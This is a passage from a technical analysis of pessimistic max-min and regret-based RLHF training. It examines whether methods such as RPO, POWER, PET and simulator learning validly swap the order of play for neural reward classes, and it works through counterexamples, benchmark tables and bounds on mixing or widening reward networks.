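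The worst-case figures are all negative, although the reference policy has a worst case of exactly 0 by construction. Training therefore didn't find the max-min policy in any of the five environments, so step 3 of the proof doesn't apply to the policies it did find. The traffic results at other correlations also suggest this, because a policy trained for ρ = 0.3 had a worst case of −22 when evaluated at ρ = 0.9, while a policy trained for ρ = 0.9 had −9,330.

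The study also doesn't cover neural version spaces. Its plausible rewards can be any functions that satisfy the constraints. Liu and colleagues point out that restricting them to neural networks would probably remove the closed form and require training an adversary alongside the policy.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

The true returns in traffic, tomato watering and RLHF illustrate the usual objection to max-min training, that it gives up real reward to protect against unlikely possibilities. Liu and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest a smaller set of plausible rewards. When they allowed only weighted sums of known features, the true return rose from 12.7 to 16.5 in traffic and from 1.25 to 3.65 in the pandemic environment. The worst case within this smaller set was also positive in both, at 0.20 and 0.65. But it fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when they used the true reward's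 features, some of which the training had not included.

Another reply keeps the same set of plausible reward models but chooses the policy whose largest *regret* over that set is smallest. A policy's regret under a reward model is the payoff of the best policy for that model minus the policy's own payoff. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies this criterion to a set of feasible rewards and traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. The paper also reports that the criterion works well for deciding what to ask people next, at least in one-shot problems.

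*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies the idea to language models. In the version they implement, the adversary may change the fitted scores for a prompt by a total of at most δ. Max-min training then maximises the average fitted score minus δ times the probability of the policy's most likely response. The penalty is the same whether or not that response has the highest score. The regret adversary instead raises the score of a single response that already scores well but that the policy seldom gives.

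Suppose two responses have fitted scores of 1 and 0.5, and δ = 1. The max-min policy gives each response half the time, even though one scores higher. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives the higher-scoring response three quarters of the time. Its worst-case regret is 0.375, compared with 0.75 for the even mix. However, its worst-case payoff is also lower, at 0.125 instead of 0.25.

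Wang and colleagues prove that if the fitted scores rank the responses correctly, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the max-min policy. They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters and scored it with a separate, stronger reward model. They didn't use this reward model to update the policy, but they did use it to set the starting δ and tune other training settings. Each method's largest improvement over the initial model was 1.43 for regret, 0.79 for max-min, 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. GRPO and PPO are standard algorithms that treat the fitted reward as correct. Regret training reached 1.43 only with a smoothed adversary and a δ that grows as the policy moves away from the initial model. Without these two refinements it reached 1.17, well above max-min but below both standard algorithms.

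This is stronger evidence against one form of max-min training than against the version-space game. The adversary here can change any response's score by the same amount, no matter how often people compared that response with others. In the version-space game, the likelihood threshold gives the adversary less room to change the scores of responses that the data cover well, so the max-min policy has a reason to prefer those responses.

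Minimizing regret also loses part of the policy-first guarantee. Suppose S is worth 0.6 for certain, the baseline is worth 0, and A is worth either 3 or −1.

| Policy | Payoff if A is worth 3 | Payoff if A is worth −1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always S (max-min) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| A with probability 0.6, otherwise S (smallest regret) | 2.04 | −0.36 | 0.96 |
| Always A | 3 | −1 | 1.6 |

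If A is worth −1, the regret policy does worse than the baseline, which can't happen with a max-min policy as long as the true reward is plausible. Which policy is better depends on whether missing a gain of 2.4 is as bad as losing the same amount, and for a harmful response it probably isn't.

Missing averages don't affect worst-case regret. In symbols, regret is

max over β of [V(β, r) − V(π, r)],

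where β runs over all policies. Each bracket is linear in r, so regret is convex in r. An averaged reward therefore never causes more regret than the worst of the reward models in the average, and adding every average to a neural version space changes no policy's worst-case regret.

If the reward model is fixed first, the policy player picks the best policy for it and the regret is always zero. The gap between the two orders therefore equals the smallest worst-case regret, even when the version space is convex. A minimax theorem doesn't apply here because the adversary maximises regret, which would have to be concave in r but is convex. The two orders do give the same value if the adversary may choose a reward model at random. In the example with A and S, an adversary who makes A worth 3 with probability 0.4 forces an expected regret of at least 0.96 on every policy.

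Regret is also harder to compute. For a fixed β, the adversary's problem is the same as in Zhan and colleagues' method with β as the baseline, but regret training must also search over β. Wang and colleagues note that problems of this kind are NP-hard in general. They avoid the difficulty because their adversary can change each response's score separately, which a neural reward model doesn't allow.

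## Do published methods that swap the order meet the condition?

When the reward model is fixed first, the best policy often has a simple formula, so a developer doesn't have to search for a new adversary every time the policy changes. Several published methods use this shortcut, but their guarantees need either a convex-like reward class or a saddle point, and a neural network of fixed size may provide neither. Regularised preference optimisation (RPO) is the clearest case because its condition is explicit and a small network can violate it.

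### From an adversary to an imitation loss

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu and colleagues replace the likelihood threshold with a price. The reward player may choose any reward model in a class R but pays for a poor fit to the comparisons. The objective is

F(π, r) = η [V(π, r) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r),

where V is the baseline-subtracted payoff, KL is the divergence from the reference policy averaged over prompts, and L is the average Bradley–Terry loss. The policy player maximises F and the reward player minimises it. A small η makes the reward player care mostly about fit. The original problem is in the policy-first order:

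max over π of min over r in R of F(π, r).

Four steps turn this into a loss that a developer can minimise directly.

1. Swap the order, so that the reward model comes first.
2. Solve for the policy. The closed form given earlier is π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z_r(x), where Z_r(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and this policy's average score minus the KL penalty is the average of β log Z_r(x).
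3. Rearrange that formula to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z_r(x). The Z terms then cancel everywhere. In L they cancel because only score differences matter, and in the payoff because the baseline's reward contains the same term with the opposite sign.
4. Replace π_r with a language model π_θ and train its weights θ.

Up to a constant, the result is

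ηβ × (average of −log π_θ(baseline response)) + (average of −log σ(β log[π_θ(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π_θ(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])).

The part with σ is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The rest is an ordinary imitation loss, which rewards the model for giving high probability to baseline responses. Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses in the dataset as the baseline, so their method is DPO with an added term for the log-probability of the chosen responses. DPO already computes that log-probability, so the extra term adds almost no computation.

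They illustrate the difference with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data contain only one comparison, in which a beat b. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy gives b zero probability, however it divides the rest between a and c. A policy trained with DPO could therefore give c, the worst response, half the time. Adding the imitation term moves all the probability to a.

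### The condition behind the swap

Steps 2 and 3 are exact. For step 1, Liu and colleagues assume that R is compact and that F is convex-like in r (their Assumption 5.5). Convex-like means that for any r₁ and r₂ in R and any weighting, some r₃ in R gives every policy an objective value no higher than the weighted average of its values under r₁ and r₂.

Their Theorem 5.6 then says that the policy from the swapped problem also solves the original one. Let π̂ be a policy-first solution, r̂ a reward-first solution and π_r̂ the best policy under r̂. The proof has three parts:

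1. Fan's theorem applies, because the policies form a convex set and F is concave in the policy. The two orders therefore have the same value.
2. Equal values make π̂ and r̂ a saddle point, so π̂ is a best policy under r̂.
3. The KL penalty leaves only one best policy under r̂, at least on prompts that can occur, so π̂ = π_r̂.

The same formulas give a bound when the values differ. Under r̂, any policy π falls short of π_r̂ by exactly ηβ KL(π ‖ π_r̂). The policy π̂ earns at least the policy-first value there, while π_r̂ earns the reward-first value. If the order gap is G, then

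KL(π̂ ‖ π_r̂) ≤ G/(ηβ).

A gap that is small relative to ηβ therefore keeps the two policies close. The theory behind RPO sets β to 1/√N and η in proportion to 1/√N (ignoring a logarithmic factor), where N is the number of comparisons. The gap would therefore have to shrink faster than 1/N for this bound to guarantee that the policies converge.

The statistical guarantee is a separate result. Theorem 5.3 proves that π̂ competes with any policy that the data cover well. Like the general policy-first guarantee, it doesn't require convexity. Only Corollary 5.7 extends the guarantee to π_r̂, the policy that RPO is meant to find, and it relies on Theorem 5.6. Without the convex-like condition, the guarantee still holds for π̂, but nobody has trained that policy.

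### Linear, Lipschitz and neural rewards

Liu and colleagues give two examples of suitable reward classes. The first is linear rewards, which qualify if the weights range over a closed, bounded and convex set. The second is "the Lipschitz continuous model class". A function is Lipschitz with constant K if its value changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs. Any weighted average of two such functions has the same property, so the class is convex. If the functions' values are also bounded and the inputs lie in a compact set, the class is compact by a standard theorem.

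Neural networks with capped weights and the usual activations are Lipschitz, but they are only some of the functions in that set, and a subset of a convex set need not be convex. In the earlier two-feature example, the reward model was |w₁x₁ + w₂x₂| with weights between −4 and 4, so every function in the class has a Lipschitz constant of at most 5.66. The average of two of these functions, |x₁| and |x₂|, also meets that bound, but no network in the class can compute it.

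The swap would be valid if R were the full Lipschitz set, but Theorem 5.3 would then give no useful statistical guarantee. Its bound grows with √(log n / N), where n is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of R to an accuracy proportional to 1/N. For Lipschitz functions of d variables, log n grows like N^d, so the bound does not shrink with more data even when d is 1. A coarser approximation would give a bound that shrinks, but very slowly when d is large, as it is for text. A developer who trains a network also isn't searching the full Lipschitz set.

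The loss tolerates a little approximation error, which the version-space game did not. If two reward models disagree about the comparisons, their average has a lower loss than the average of their two losses. A network that slightly misses the averaged reward can then still serve as r₃, as long as the effect of its errors is smaller than this gap. But the adversary is there to exploit disagreements about responses nobody compared, and reward models that differ only on those responses make the same predictions on the data, so the gap is zero.

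### The reward class inside a policy network

RPO has no separate reward model, so step 4 determines its reward class. Each setting of the language model's weights gives the reward β log(π_θ/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. Averaging two of these rewards corresponds to taking the geometric mean of the two policies' probabilities and rescaling. The reward class is therefore convex only if every weighted geometric mean of two policies in the network class, once rescaled, is also in the network class.

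This is true of a table with one free number for every prompt and response, and of a softmax over whole responses whose scores are linear in fixed features. It is not true of a language model that writes one token at a time, even if the model can average next-token log-probabilities perfectly.

Suppose two models write two-token responses, and both begin with "a" or "b" with equal probability. After "a", both always write "c". After "b", one model writes "c" with probability 0.9 and "d" with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse. The geometric means of the two models' probabilities for "a c", "b c" and "b d" are 0.5, 0.15 and 0.15, or 0.625, 0.1875 and 0.1875 after rescaling to sum to 1. The policy for the averaged reward therefore begins with "a" 62.5 per cent of the time, although both models begin with it half the time. It has to make "b" less likely at the first token because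 the models disagree at the second. A network that averaged the two models' next-token log-probabilities and rescaled at each step would still begin with "a" half the time.

The output layer is a further obstacle. Yang and colleagues showed that a softmax model's table of log-probabilities has limited rank, and the average of two such tables can have almost twice the rank of either. These obstacles don't prove that a particular large model can't represent the averages, but they do mean that Assumption 5.5 is a claim about the language model's architecture, and neither of the two examples supports it.

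### A swap that fails

The two-feature network meets the compactness requirement but not the other one. This example reuses the earlier ten comparisons and the new prompt, on which A scores |w₁|, B scores |w₂| and the baseline scores 0. It replaces the threshold with RPO's objective, using η = 0.2, β = 1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability.

When the policy moves first, its best choice is an even mix of A and B, because the objective treats them alike and is concave in the policy. The even mix incurs no KL penalty. The reward player's best reply puts all the weight on one feature, because weight on the other would raise the policy's payoff and worsen the fit. With weights (w, 0), the objective is 0.1w + ln(1 + e^(−w)). Its minimum is 0.325, at w = ln 9 ≈ 2.197.

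When the reward player moves first, it again does best to use one feature, but now the policy adapts to its choice. The objective is 0.2 ln((e^w + 1)/2) + ln(1 + e^(−w)), which is lowest at w = ln 5 ≈ 1.609, where it equals 0.402. The best policy under these weights gives A with probability 5/6, or 1/6 if the reward player uses the other feature.

| | Policy-first order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
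| Probability of A | 1/2 | 5/6 or 1/6 |
| Value of the problem | 0.325 | 0.402 |
| Worst-case objective of the resulting policy | 0.325 | 0.098 |

The worst reward model for the swapped policy puts a weight of 3.367 on the feature of the response that the policy rarely gives. This reward model fits the data well, with an average loss of 0.034 compared with 0.018 for the best fit. Under this model, the swapped policy earns 0.56 and the even mix earns 1.68.

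The convex-likeness premise fails. Let r₁ and r₂ have weights (2.197, 0) and (0, 2.197), and average their objectives equally. Leaving out the KL term, which is the same on both sides, the average is 0.325 for every policy. A suitable r₃ would have to keep the objective at or below 0.325 for both "always A" and "always B". But one of these two policies collects M, the larger of r₃'s absolute weights, so its objective is at least 0.2M + ln(1 + e^(−M)), which never falls below 0.500. The uniqueness step of the proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply here because the even mix isn't a best policy under the reward-first solution.

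A smaller η doesn't help. Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005 in their experiments. With that value and β still at 1, the reward player raises the weight to its cap of 4 and the swapped policy gives A 98 per cent of the time. If the true weights are (0, 4), that policy earns 0.07, compared with 2 for the even mix.

Unlike in RPO as used in practice, the reference policy in the example never gives the baseline response, so the imitation loss in the final formula would be undefined. Giving that response a tiny reference probability fixes this and changes both values only slightly, so the gap between them remains.

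### POWER, PET and simulator learning

Three other methods put the reward or model first, for different reasons. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) proposes POWER, which is closely related to RPO. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposes pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), which trains a cautious reward model for later use. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) studies learned simulators and extends the idea to reward models.

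| Method | Order solved | What the argument assumes | What holds without a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Reward first, derived from a policy-first problem | Compact, convex-like reward class | Guarantee for the policy-first solution |
| POWER | Reward first, derived from a policy-first problem | Regularity conditions on the reward class | Guarantee for the policy-first solution |
| PET | Reward first from the start | No stated convexity, but the proof needs a saddle point | Exact solution of the inner maximisation |
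| Simulator learning | Model first from the start | Data that cover every policy of interest | Bounds on the model's error for all those policies |

**POWER** keeps RPO's adversary but replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for weighted entropy, −Σ w(y) π(y) log π(y). The recommended weight w(y) is 1/(response length). Rashidinejad and Tian prove their performance guarantee (Theorem 1) for the policy-first solution. Their Proposition 3 then converts the problem into a single training loss "under certain regularity conditions" on the reward class (Assumption 1).

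Any condition that justifies the swap must exclude the two-feature network, because the order of play still changes the value of POWER's objective there. With w(y) = 1 for both responses, the entropy of a policy is ln 2 minus its KL divergence from the even mix. POWER's objective is then RPO's plus a constant of 0.139, so the values for the two orders are 0.464 and 0.541, and the gap is still 0.077.

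Rashidinejad and Tian also analyse the final loss directly on a problem with three responses. With probability of at least about 10 per cent, annotators compare a bad response exactly once and it wins by luck. DPO's expected reward is then more than 0.15 below that of the best policy in the class. POWER finds that best policy, provided η exceeds a threshold that falls as the amount of data grows. This result doesn't depend on Proposition 3, but it isn't evidence about neural rewards, because each response has its own parameter between 0 and 1 and the implied reward class is therefore a box, which is convex. The proof also fixes the parameters of the two well-covered responses at their best values.

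**PET** drops the KL penalty and restricts the policy player to best-of-n sampling. A best-of-n policy draws n responses from a base model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Xu and colleagues look for the reward model that minimises

(score of its own best-of-n policy) − (score of a reference policy) + (a weight × the loss on the comparisons).

No best-of-n policy with the same base model and n scores higher under r than the one that ranks samples by r itself. The inner maximisation is therefore exact, and gradient descent on the reward model is enough.

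Their Theorem 3.3 says that the resulting policy π̂ competes with every best-of-n policy that the data cover. The proof splits the shortfall much as in the earlier analysis of a pre-selected reward. To control how far the chosen reward r̂ overrates π̂, it uses the inequality

(objective of π̂ under r̂) ≤ (objective of π̂ under the true reward).

This would follow if r̂ were a worst-case reward for π̂. It need not be, because r̂ is the reward model under which the best policy's payoff is lowest. In the first two-response example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit equally well. Suppose PET selects (1, 0), the base model gives each response half the time, and n is 64. The policy then almost always gives A. If (0, 1) is the true reward, the inequality fails, because it requires a number close to 1 to be at most a number close to 0.

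A saddle point would repair the proof, but it is harder to establish one for PET than for RPO. PET's policy class isn't convex either. For example, if the base model gives A half the time and n = 2, a best-of-n policy can give A only with probability 1/4, 3/4, or, if the scores are tied and the choice is random, 1/2. PET also drops the KL penalty, so the best policy under r̂ may not be unique. Xu and colleagues correctly point out that removing the penalty also removes a term from the performance bound, but RPO's proof used the penalty to show that the trained policy is the policy-first solution.

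**Simulator learning** has a different payoff, for which the model-first order is the natural one. Dann and colleagues choose a simulator to minimise the largest difference, over all policies of interest, between a policy's value in the real world and its value in the simulator. The reward-model version is

min over r̂ of max over π of |value of π under the true reward − value of π under r̂|.

If this largest difference is ε, the policy that is best under r̂ has a true value within 2ε of the best possible, because the value under r̂ can be off by up to ε for both the best policy and the chosen one. This argument doesn't require swapping the order of play, and it holds for neural networks of any shape.

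The difficulty is then getting data that cover every policy of interest. Dann and colleagues bound the difference by the model's average error on the data times a coverage constant κ, which is an upper bound on the ratio of how often any of these policies takes an action to how often that action appears in the data. If a response makes up one in a thousand of the data and some policy always gives it, κ is at least 1,000, so an average error of 0.001 gives a bound of at least 1. The policy-first guarantee needs the data to cover only the comparison policy. Dann and colleagues' reward-model formula also subtracts no baseline, so it depends on constant shifts in the reward that comparisons can't detect.

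The proof that repeated play converges also relies on convexity. Theorem 11 considers a game between the simulator and the distribution from which it collects data. It shows that the players' time-averaged choices approach a saddle point if both have vanishing regret, meaning that in the long run neither does worse on average than its best fixed choice in hindsight. The payoff is convex in the simulator's transition probabilities, but the average of several networks' predictions may lie outside the model class.

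Vanishing regret can be impossible to achieve. Suppose the true reward of both responses is 0 and the model player must assign them rewards of either (1, 0) or (0, 1) in each round. An opponent who can predict the choice always selects the response with an error of 1. The better of the two fixed choices would have had an average error of at most 1/2, so the regret averages at least 1/2 per round.

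Dann and colleagues tested the simulator version on five control tasks, where it reduced prediction error in the most sensitive regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary fitting. They report no experiments with reward models learned from human comparisons.

### What the benchmarks measure

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. GPT-4 preferred RPO's responses to DPO's 56 per cent of the time for the Mistral model and 54 per cent for the Gemma model. Each figure is based on 150 prompts, so its standard error is up to 4 percentage points. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, the Mistral model scored 7.38 with RPO and 7.28 with DPO, and the Gemma model scored 7.92 and 7.69. The probability of the chosen responses also fell less during training with RPO than with DPO, as one would expect because RPO's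 loss rewards high probability on those responses.

Later comparisons were less favourable. The table lists eight results, including tests of the same combination by Xu and colleagues and by Rashidinejad and Tian, who call it DPO+SFT. AlpacaEval figures are win rates against a version of GPT-4, adjusted for response length.

| Source | Test | DPO | DPO with imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | AlpacaEval, Mistral-based | 21.2 | 23.3 |
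| Liu and colleagues | AlpacaEval, Gemma-based | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Win rate against human summaries | 38.8 | 34.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Positive film reviews | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian | AlpacaEval, base model, small dataset | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian | AlpacaEval, instruction-tuned model, small dataset | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian | AlpacaEval, base model, large dataset | 22.5 | 19.1 |
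| Rashidinejad and Tian | AlpacaEval, instruction-tuned model, large dataset | 44.2 | 46.0 |

The imitation term helped in three of the eight. Improvement in all eight would still have been weak evidence about the swap, because every row compares DPO with and without an extra loss, and that loss might help simply because the chosen responses are good ones to imitate. Liu and colleagues cite two other methods that add a similar term without deriving it from an adversary.

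POWER's results have the same limitation. The version that also adjusts preference labels during training beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 4.5 to 13.0 points across the four settings. But POWER also divides log-probabilities by response length, as does SimPO, a method with no adversary. SimPO beat DPO in three of the four settings, and in one of those it scored slightly higher than the version of POWER without the label adjustment.

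PET's experiments come closer to the purpose of an adversarial reward. Xu and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters to summarise posts, and another language model compared the results with human summaries. Best-of-64 sampling won 39.2 per cent of the time with the PET reward and 32.0 per cent with the ordinary one. They also trained policies on each reward with PPO:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
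|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 7.2 |
| After PET | 36.0 | 40.8 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward ruined the policy, while training on the PET reward worked well. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning removed errors that PPO would otherwise have exploited. But PET's policy was barely better than one trained the usual way, on an ordinary reward with a KL penalty. It scored 40.8 against 40.2, and the averages over two training runs were 41.4 and 40.5. In direct comparisons of the two policies' summaries, PET's won 57.2 per cent of the time.

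These results show that a reward-first method can produce a good policy by a particular judge's preferences. They don't show that it produces the policy-first policy, or one with the same guarantee. A benchmark has one judge, while the guarantee concerns every reward model that fits the data. In the two-feature example, a judge who scored responses with the weights (1.609, 0) would prefer the swapped policy to the even mix, scoring them 1.34 and 0.80.

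A direct test would hold the trained policy fixed and search the same reward class for a model that lowers the objective. If the swap is valid and training has solved the reward-first problem, no model in that class can lower the objective below the reward-first value. In the two-feature example, the search would quickly find a reward model that gives 0.098, below the training problem's value of 0.402. One such model is enough to show that the trained pair isn't a saddle point, although a search that finds none proves little.

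## Can mixing reward models or widening the network close the gap?

RPO's guarantee requires a reward class that contains certain averages, and a class of fixed-size networks may not contain them. A developer can add them by averaging the scores of several plausible networks, or by training one network wide enough to compute the averages. Averaging plausible networks leaves the policy-first guarantee unchanged, and with a moderate KL penalty, a dozen or so networks can make the gap small. Widening can also close the gap, but it may lower the guarantee, because a wider network can fit the data in ways that no narrow network can.

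### How many reward models does the average need?

Let π* be the best policy in the policy-first order, and let v be its worst-case payoff. If the reward player can use any average of plausible reward models, π* forms a saddle point with the least favourable average, r̄. As shown earlier, every reward model in r̄ gives π* exactly v, so π* is optimal for an average of its own worst-case rewards.

A KL penalty makes π* the only optimal policy for r̄, so a developer who knew r̄ could find π* by training on r̄. Without the penalty, other policies might tie with π*, and training could produce one of them instead.

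For one prompt with n responses, mixing at most n reward models is enough to produce r̄. Each reward model is a point in n-dimensional space whose coordinates are the responses' scores relative to the baseline. The worst-case reward models for π* all give it the same payoff. This is one linear equation, so their points lie in a flat region of n − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them, which is n here. This limit can't be lowered in general, because producing r̄ takes all 1,000 reward models in the earlier example where each favours a different response.

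This count is too large to be useful for a language model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^2500 responses of 500 tokens. An approximate average needs far fewer reward models. This follows from a result in Lipton and Young's *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, which Althöfer found independently. Suppose that all scores lie between 0 and 1, the baseline is worth 0, and there is no KL penalty yet. Draw k reward models at random, each with probability equal to its weight in r̄, and average their scores equally.

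1. Under r̄, no response scores above v, because otherwise some policy would earn more than v.
2. For any one response, the sampled average is the mean of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, whose expected value is at most v. By Hoeffding's inequality, it reaches v + ε with probability at most e^(−2kε²).
3. The probability that this happens for at least one of the n responses is at most n e^(−2kε²), which is below 1 once k exceeds ln(n)/(2ε²).
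4. Some draw of k reward models therefore keeps every response below v + ε.

If the reward player may use equal-weight averages of more than ln(n)/(2ε²) plausible reward models, the order gap is less than ε. For the 500-token responses, ln(n) is about 5,756, so the bound requires about 290,000 reward models when ε is 0.1. A million prompts would add only about 700. A baseline whose score varies between reward models has a larger effect, because it can double the range of the payoffs and so quadruple the number required.

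This is a worst-case upper bound, and far fewer reward models may be needed. In the example with 1,000 responses, the bound is 346 reward models at an error of 0.1, but ten are enough because their average gives no response a score above 1/10. In the two-feature example, two reward models give the exact average.

### A KL penalty reduces the number

The large number comes from guarding against policies that put all their probability on one response out of 10^2500. The KL penalty already discourages such policies, and accounting for it removes the number of responses from the bound.

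Draw k reward models as before and call their equal-weight average r_k. Recall that the best payoff under a reward r is B(r) = β ln E[e^(r/β)], where E averages over the reference policy's responses. For each response, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expected value of e^(r_k/β) over the random draw by e^(r̄/β) × e^(1/(8kβ²)). Average this over responses, take the logarithm and multiply by β. The logarithm is concave, so the expected logarithm is no higher than the logarithm of the expected value, and

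expected B(r_k) ≤ B(r̄) + 1/(8kβ).

At least one draw does no worse than the expected value, so the order gap with averages of k reward models is at most 1/(8kβ), for any number of prompts and responses. A baseline whose score varies doesn't change this, because its average score over the draws equals its score under r̄.

| KL weight β, with scores from 0 to 1 | Reward models that guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 |
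|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 125 |
| No penalty, 500-token responses | about 290,000 |

Getting the policy right takes more reward models than getting the value right. By the argument used for RPO, the KL divergence of π* from the policy trained on r_k is at most the gap divided by β, or 1/(8kβ²). At β = 0.1, thirteen reward models only limit this divergence to 0.96, so the two policies can still differ considerably. Reducing the limit to 0.01 takes 1,250 reward models.

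These bounds prove that a good set of reward models exists, but they don't identify it. The developer can look for one by building up a list of reward models. At each step, the developer finds the least favourable average of the models on the list, trains the best policy for that average, and adds a plausible reward model that gives the policy a lower payoff than the average does. In the earlier example with a safe response S, suppose the list starts with (1, 0, 0.6). The best policy always gives A, and the search returns (0, 1, 0.6). The equal average of these two models gives A and B a score of 0.5 each and S a score of 0.6, so the next policy always gives S. The process then stops because no plausible reward model gives this policy less than 0.6.

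At every stage, the policy-first value lies between the current policy's worst-case payoff and its payoff under the current average. When these two payoffs are close, the policy is nearly optimal. This check can fail if the search misses the worst reward model, because the computed worst-case payoff is then too high.

### One larger network in place of several

A developer may prefer to train one network instead of storing many. For any feedforward architecture, a wider network can compute the average of k networks with that architecture. It contains the k networks side by side, with no connections between them and with their final-layer weights divided by k, so it has k times as many parameters as one of them. Gidel and colleagues base their limited-capacity minimax theorem on this construction and a similar one for probability distributions.

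Each distribution comes from a network that turns a random number between 0 and 1 into an output. A larger network can mix several of these networks by giving each its own part of the interval and switching between them with steep ramps. The ramps cause a small error, which shrinks as the cap on the weights rises.

The theorem also requires the payoff to be linear in each player's function or distribution, as V is without a KL penalty. Gidel and colleagues first show that small mixtures come within ε of the value the players would reach with unlimited averaging. Their proof resembles Lipton and Young's, but they count the regions of weight space that an opponent might occupy instead of the opponent's options. The size of the mixture therefore grows in proportion to the opponent's number of parameters. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, a payoff range of 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound exceeds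 a trillion reward models. Counting responses gives a much smaller bound here.

The proof then replaces each mixture with one larger network. This gives a pair of networks, each with p parameters, such that neither player could gain more than about ε by switching to a network below a certain size. That size limit grows only like ε√p, divided by a logarithmic factor. With a billion parameters per network, ε = 0.1 and payoffs spanning a range of 1, the theorem covers only switches to networks with at most about 1,600 parameters.

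This is much weaker than showing that the two orders have equal values. In the version-space game, the worst-case reward is a network of the same size as the other plausible reward models, and the theorem does not establish how much such a network could lower the policy's payoff.

Gidel and colleagues tested the idea on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide an army among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. They used three battlefields, equal armies and a smoothed payoff. Each player was a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 16 units, which turned 16 random numbers into an allocation, though the theorem covers only the case of one random number. They trained both networks together by gradient steps, with 40 random seeds. To measure how exploitable a network was, they sampled 5,000 of its allocations and searched for the single allocation that did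 best against them.

As training went on, this best reply gained less and less. The networks also learned to avoid splitting evenly or putting everything on one battlefield, both of which lose to an opponent who concentrates on two. The test is stricter than the theorem in one respect, because the best reply could be any allocation, not just one a small network could produce. But Blotto has no equivalent of a likelihood threshold, and three battlefields give a far simpler set of options than text does.

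### Does training find the saddle point?

Even when a saddle point exists, gradient training may not reach it. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that it does for one class of games between networks with a single hidden layer, when the players take turns making gradient steps. If the hidden layers are wide enough and the initial weights are random with suitably small variance, the networks converge to a saddle point exponentially fast with high probability.

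Width matters because, in a very wide random network, small changes to the weights can move the outputs on the training examples in any direction. The proof shows that the weights move only a short distance during training, so this remains true throughout. A game that is well behaved as a function of the outputs is therefore also well behaved for gradient steps on the weights.

The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the number of input features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 examples with 1,000 features would require a hidden layer of a billion units. In ordinary one-player training, the required width grows only linearly with the number of examples.

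The theorem doesn't apply directly to the game between a policy and a reward model. It needs a payoff that is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, meaning it curves by at least a fixed amount in every direction. V is linear in the reward, so it lacks this curvature. The Bradley–Terry loss adds curvature on the compared responses but not on the others, and the reward player lowers V mostly through those other responses.

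Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also assume that a saddle point exists. They defend this partly by suggesting that classical minimax theorems guarantee one when the weights are bounded. But those theorems also require convexity, which bounding the weights doesn't provide. A better defence would be that a network this wide can produce almost any outputs on a finite set of examples, so the achievable outputs nearly fill a convex set, although that flexibility is a drawback in a reward model.

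### What widening does to the gap

If a wider class of reward networks contains a narrower one and both use the same likelihood threshold, every network that is plausible in the narrower class is also plausible in the wider one. The reward player therefore has more options, so neither value can rise.

Suppose the wider class contains r̄, the least favourable average of the plausible narrow networks. Because the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, r̄ meets the threshold. The best policy under r̄ earns the narrow class's policy-first value, so the wider class's reward-first value can't be higher than that. Subtracting the wider class's policy-first value from both sides gives

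gap of the wider class ≤ (narrow policy-first value) − (wide policy-first value).

The remaining gap is at most the amount by which widening the network lowers the guarantee. If the guarantee doesn't fall, the gap is zero. If the wider class contains only an average of k plausible networks, the bound on the gap grows by the approximation error, which is at most 1/(8kβ) for the best choice of those networks.

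In the two-feature example, doubling the network from two ReLU units to four closes the gap completely. The reward model becomes

r(x) = |w₁x₁ + w₂x₂| + |u₁x₁ + u₂x₂|.

The wider network can compute the average (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2, which the smaller network could not, by setting w = (1/2, 0) and u = (0, 1/2). Every policy earns 1/2 under this reward, so the value cannot exceed 1/2 in either order of play.

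The guarantee doesn't fall below 1/2 either. As before, the threshold requires the two old winning responses to score at least 1 on average. That average equals the larger of |w₁| and |w₂| plus the larger of |u₁| and |u₂|, so the four absolute weights must add up to at least 1. The even mix of A and B scores half that sum, which is at least 1/2.

If the developer keeps the same slack but measures it from the larger network's better fit, the threshold tightens slightly, and both values are about 0.53 instead of 0.5.

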